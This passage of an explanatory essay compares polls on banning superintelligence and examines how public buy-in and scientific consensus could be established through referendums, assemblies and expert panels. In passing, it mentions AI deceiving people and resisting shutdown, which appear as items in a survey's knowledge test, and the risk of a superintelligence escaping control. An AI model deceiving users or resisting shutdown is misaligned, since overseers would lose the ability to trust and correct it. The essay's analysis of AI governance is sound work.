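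A year later, Bryson Gillette ran its own poll, which Mousicos (2026) describes in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. It defined superintelligence as AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including research, strategy and persuasion. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill from two progressive politicians, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The other polls in the table come from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Fox News, whose results Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

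| Sponsor | Date and sample | What they asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 29 September to 5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | How should companies develop superhuman AI, if at all? | 64% never, or only once it is safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| Fox News | 12 to 15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
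| AI Policy Institute | 10 to 11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Should companies have to show that they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it? | 82% yes, 8% no |
| Data for Progress | September 2026; more than 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette | Late September 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI? | 58% oppose |
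| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026; adults | Which of four speeds should AI companies in the US choose? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety; 47% slow down |

None of these questions asks voters to choose between a ban and a careful developer going first, which is the choice in the responsible-builder-first argument. The Fox News question comes closest because it mentions a foreign rival, but only about a fifth of voters wanted to hurry.

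Campaigners sometimes claim more than their data support. Hardin records that Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who chose development as quickly as possible, so it includes people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The 64% in the institute's headline also combines two groups. About 30% of adults wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI, while the other 34% or so favoured something like the Statement's conditional ban.

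In the institute's survey, opposition to superintelligence was more common among people who knew more about what AI can already do. Of those who scored highest on a test of this knowledge, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. However, respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so the test partly measured awareness of the dangers. People who worked in AI were much less worried, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

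### Whom do people trust to decide?

Most Americans have little trust in AI companies or in the government's ability to regulate AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

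People outside the United States have even less reason to accept an American decision. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China.

Poll answers about who should decide depend heavily on the options offered. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, international scientific organisations came first, followed closely by national regulators, and companies came fourth. A Fox News poll didn't list scientific organisations as an option, and the technology industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). Only 11% chose the president. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between standards led by government and standards led by companies, 62% chose government and 24% chose companies.

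Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, surveyed people on who should make the rules and let them choose more than one answer. About 54% said the government should make them and 53% said companies should make them together, but only 16% would let each company write its own. Opinion on testing was clearer, with 72% wanting independent experts to do it.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, in which respondents from both parties said the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, sponsored the poll. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so people may want a say without being willing to spend much time or political effort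 on it.

### How wording moves the answer

The AI Policy Institute's poll is the best evidence on how wording affects answers, because the same voters compared a ban with different alternatives. The ban would stop systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
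| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully report that voters favor their side by more than three to one. Most voters seem to want somebody to control AI, and they support a ban mainly when it is the only form of control on offer. But 82% of the same sample agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. If no developer can yet do that, this condition amounts to a ban on superintelligence.

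Asking people whether they support a single proposal also tends to produce high figures. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% must have supported both. When Quinnipiac made people choose one speed, only 30% chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These questions concerned AI in general, though, and someone who wants better chatbots may oppose superintelligence.

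Support for slowing down is much more consistent. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

### How could anyone establish "strong public buy-in"?

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that no developer had asked humanity whether superintelligence was acceptable, but that his organisation had. Its poll surveyed 2,000 people, all of them American. A poll can show that public support is lacking, and on present figures it clearly is, but a decision to lift a ban would need a more demanding procedure.

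| Method | Who decides? | What do they learn first? | Who declares the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Everyone who votes | Whatever the campaigns and the press tell them | An electoral authority |
| Legislature's vote | Elected representatives | Evidence from hearings and lobbyists | The legislature |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 100 to 150 people chosen by lottery | Evidence from experts over several weekends | The assembly, but a government decides what to do |
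| Opinion poll | Usually 1,000 to 2,000 people | A short description, or nothing | The pollster or sponsor |

Referendums have settled disputes about technology. In 1978, 50.5% of Austrian voters rejected nuclear power, and a finished reactor at Zwentendorf never opened. In 2005, 56% of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, which parliament has since extended several times. But the United States has no national referendum, and voters can't easily attach conditions to a yes-or-no answer.

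A legislature can write detailed conditions and change them later. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) covers the 23 September launch of the bill, which would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. A later Congress could lift such a ban by an ordinary vote. That vote might not reflect strong public support, because most voters choose their representatives for reasons other than AI, especially if AI is their lowest priority.

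Citizens' assemblies avoid some of these problems because members have time to learn and do not need to win re-election. In 2017, 64% of an Irish assembly of 99 citizens voted to recommend legal abortion without restriction as to reasons. A year later, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the constitutional ban on abortion. An assembly can still go wrong if its organisers choose one-sided experts, and chance matters in such a small group. If an informed public would split evenly on a proposal, a random assembly of 100 would have a majority in favour 46% of the time, but at least 60% in favour only 3% of the time.

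Any threshold is partly arbitrary. In 2005, 57.7% of voters in British Columbia supported a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had designed, but the government had required 60%, so the old system stayed. Requiring more than a simple majority makes sense for superintelligence because voters who regret keeping a ban can vote again, while a mistaken approval could leave nobody able to make another decision. The higher threshold does favour delay, and people who expect superintelligence to save many lives will object to it for that reason.

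A workable procedure might begin with assemblies in many countries, which would hear the evidence and draft a common question. Each country could then hold a referendum or a vote in its legislature, and an electoral authority with no stake in AI would declare the result. This would still exclude people in dictatorships, who have as much to lose as anyone. The organisers would have to fix the question and the threshold for approval before any developer was ready to build. Otherwise, the developer's supporters could argue for a threshold that matched the level of support it already had.

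### How could anyone establish "broad scientific consensus"?

If every expert put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, their agreement would be a good reason not to proceed. Anyone testing for the kind of consensus the Statement describes must therefore specify a particular design and a maximum acceptable risk, then ask how many experts believe the design stays below that maximum. Scientists can estimate the risk, but the choice of maximum belongs at least partly to the public.

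Surveys can measure opinion. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. A survey of this kind counts every response equally, including those from researchers who have never studied how to control AI.

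A panel can examine the evidence more closely. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. Five physicists, four of them from CERN, the laboratory building the machine, reviewed the evidence and concluded that it was safe. A committee of outside scientists endorsed their conclusion. The physicists' best argument was that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm. Superintelligence has no such natural precedent, so a panel would have to rely on theory and on tests of weaker systems.

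Who sits on the panel would matter even more. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that want approval. They could give evidence but not vote, and national academies could choose members with no financial interest and publish any dissent. The builder should also bear the burden of proof. Hansson points out that scientists normally expect people who claim an effect to prove it, which keeps textbooks reliable but can lead governments to ignore early signs of danger. The panel should therefore not treat a lack of proof that a superintelligence would escape control as a consensus that it would stay under control.

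### What the companies have asked the public

In its 2023 essay on superintelligence, OpenAI said people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of AI systems, but admitted that it did not know how to design a mechanism for this. Three days later, it offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments, and nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied.

One of the winning teams asked 500 Americans which values ChatGPT should follow in difficult conversations, such as one with a woman considering an abortion. Participants judged which values were wiser, and 89% thought the result was fair even if it did not favour their own values. Another team used online discussions to draft policies on how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars, and each policy got 75% to 81% support. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to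 judge chatbot answers, compared their views with its written rules for its models, and changed some of the rules.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the most widely supported principles into a constitution, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own, and trained a small model on it. The model performed as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's constitution, and showed less social bias.

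These experiments suggest that ordinary people can agree on fairly difficult questions about AI when they have a structured way to do it. But the companies chose the questions and kept the right to ignore the answers. They asked how a model should behave, not whether anyone should build superintelligence, or who. OpenAI's essay had already argued against trying to stop superintelligence, which left the public to decide the rules for a technology the company meant to build anyway.
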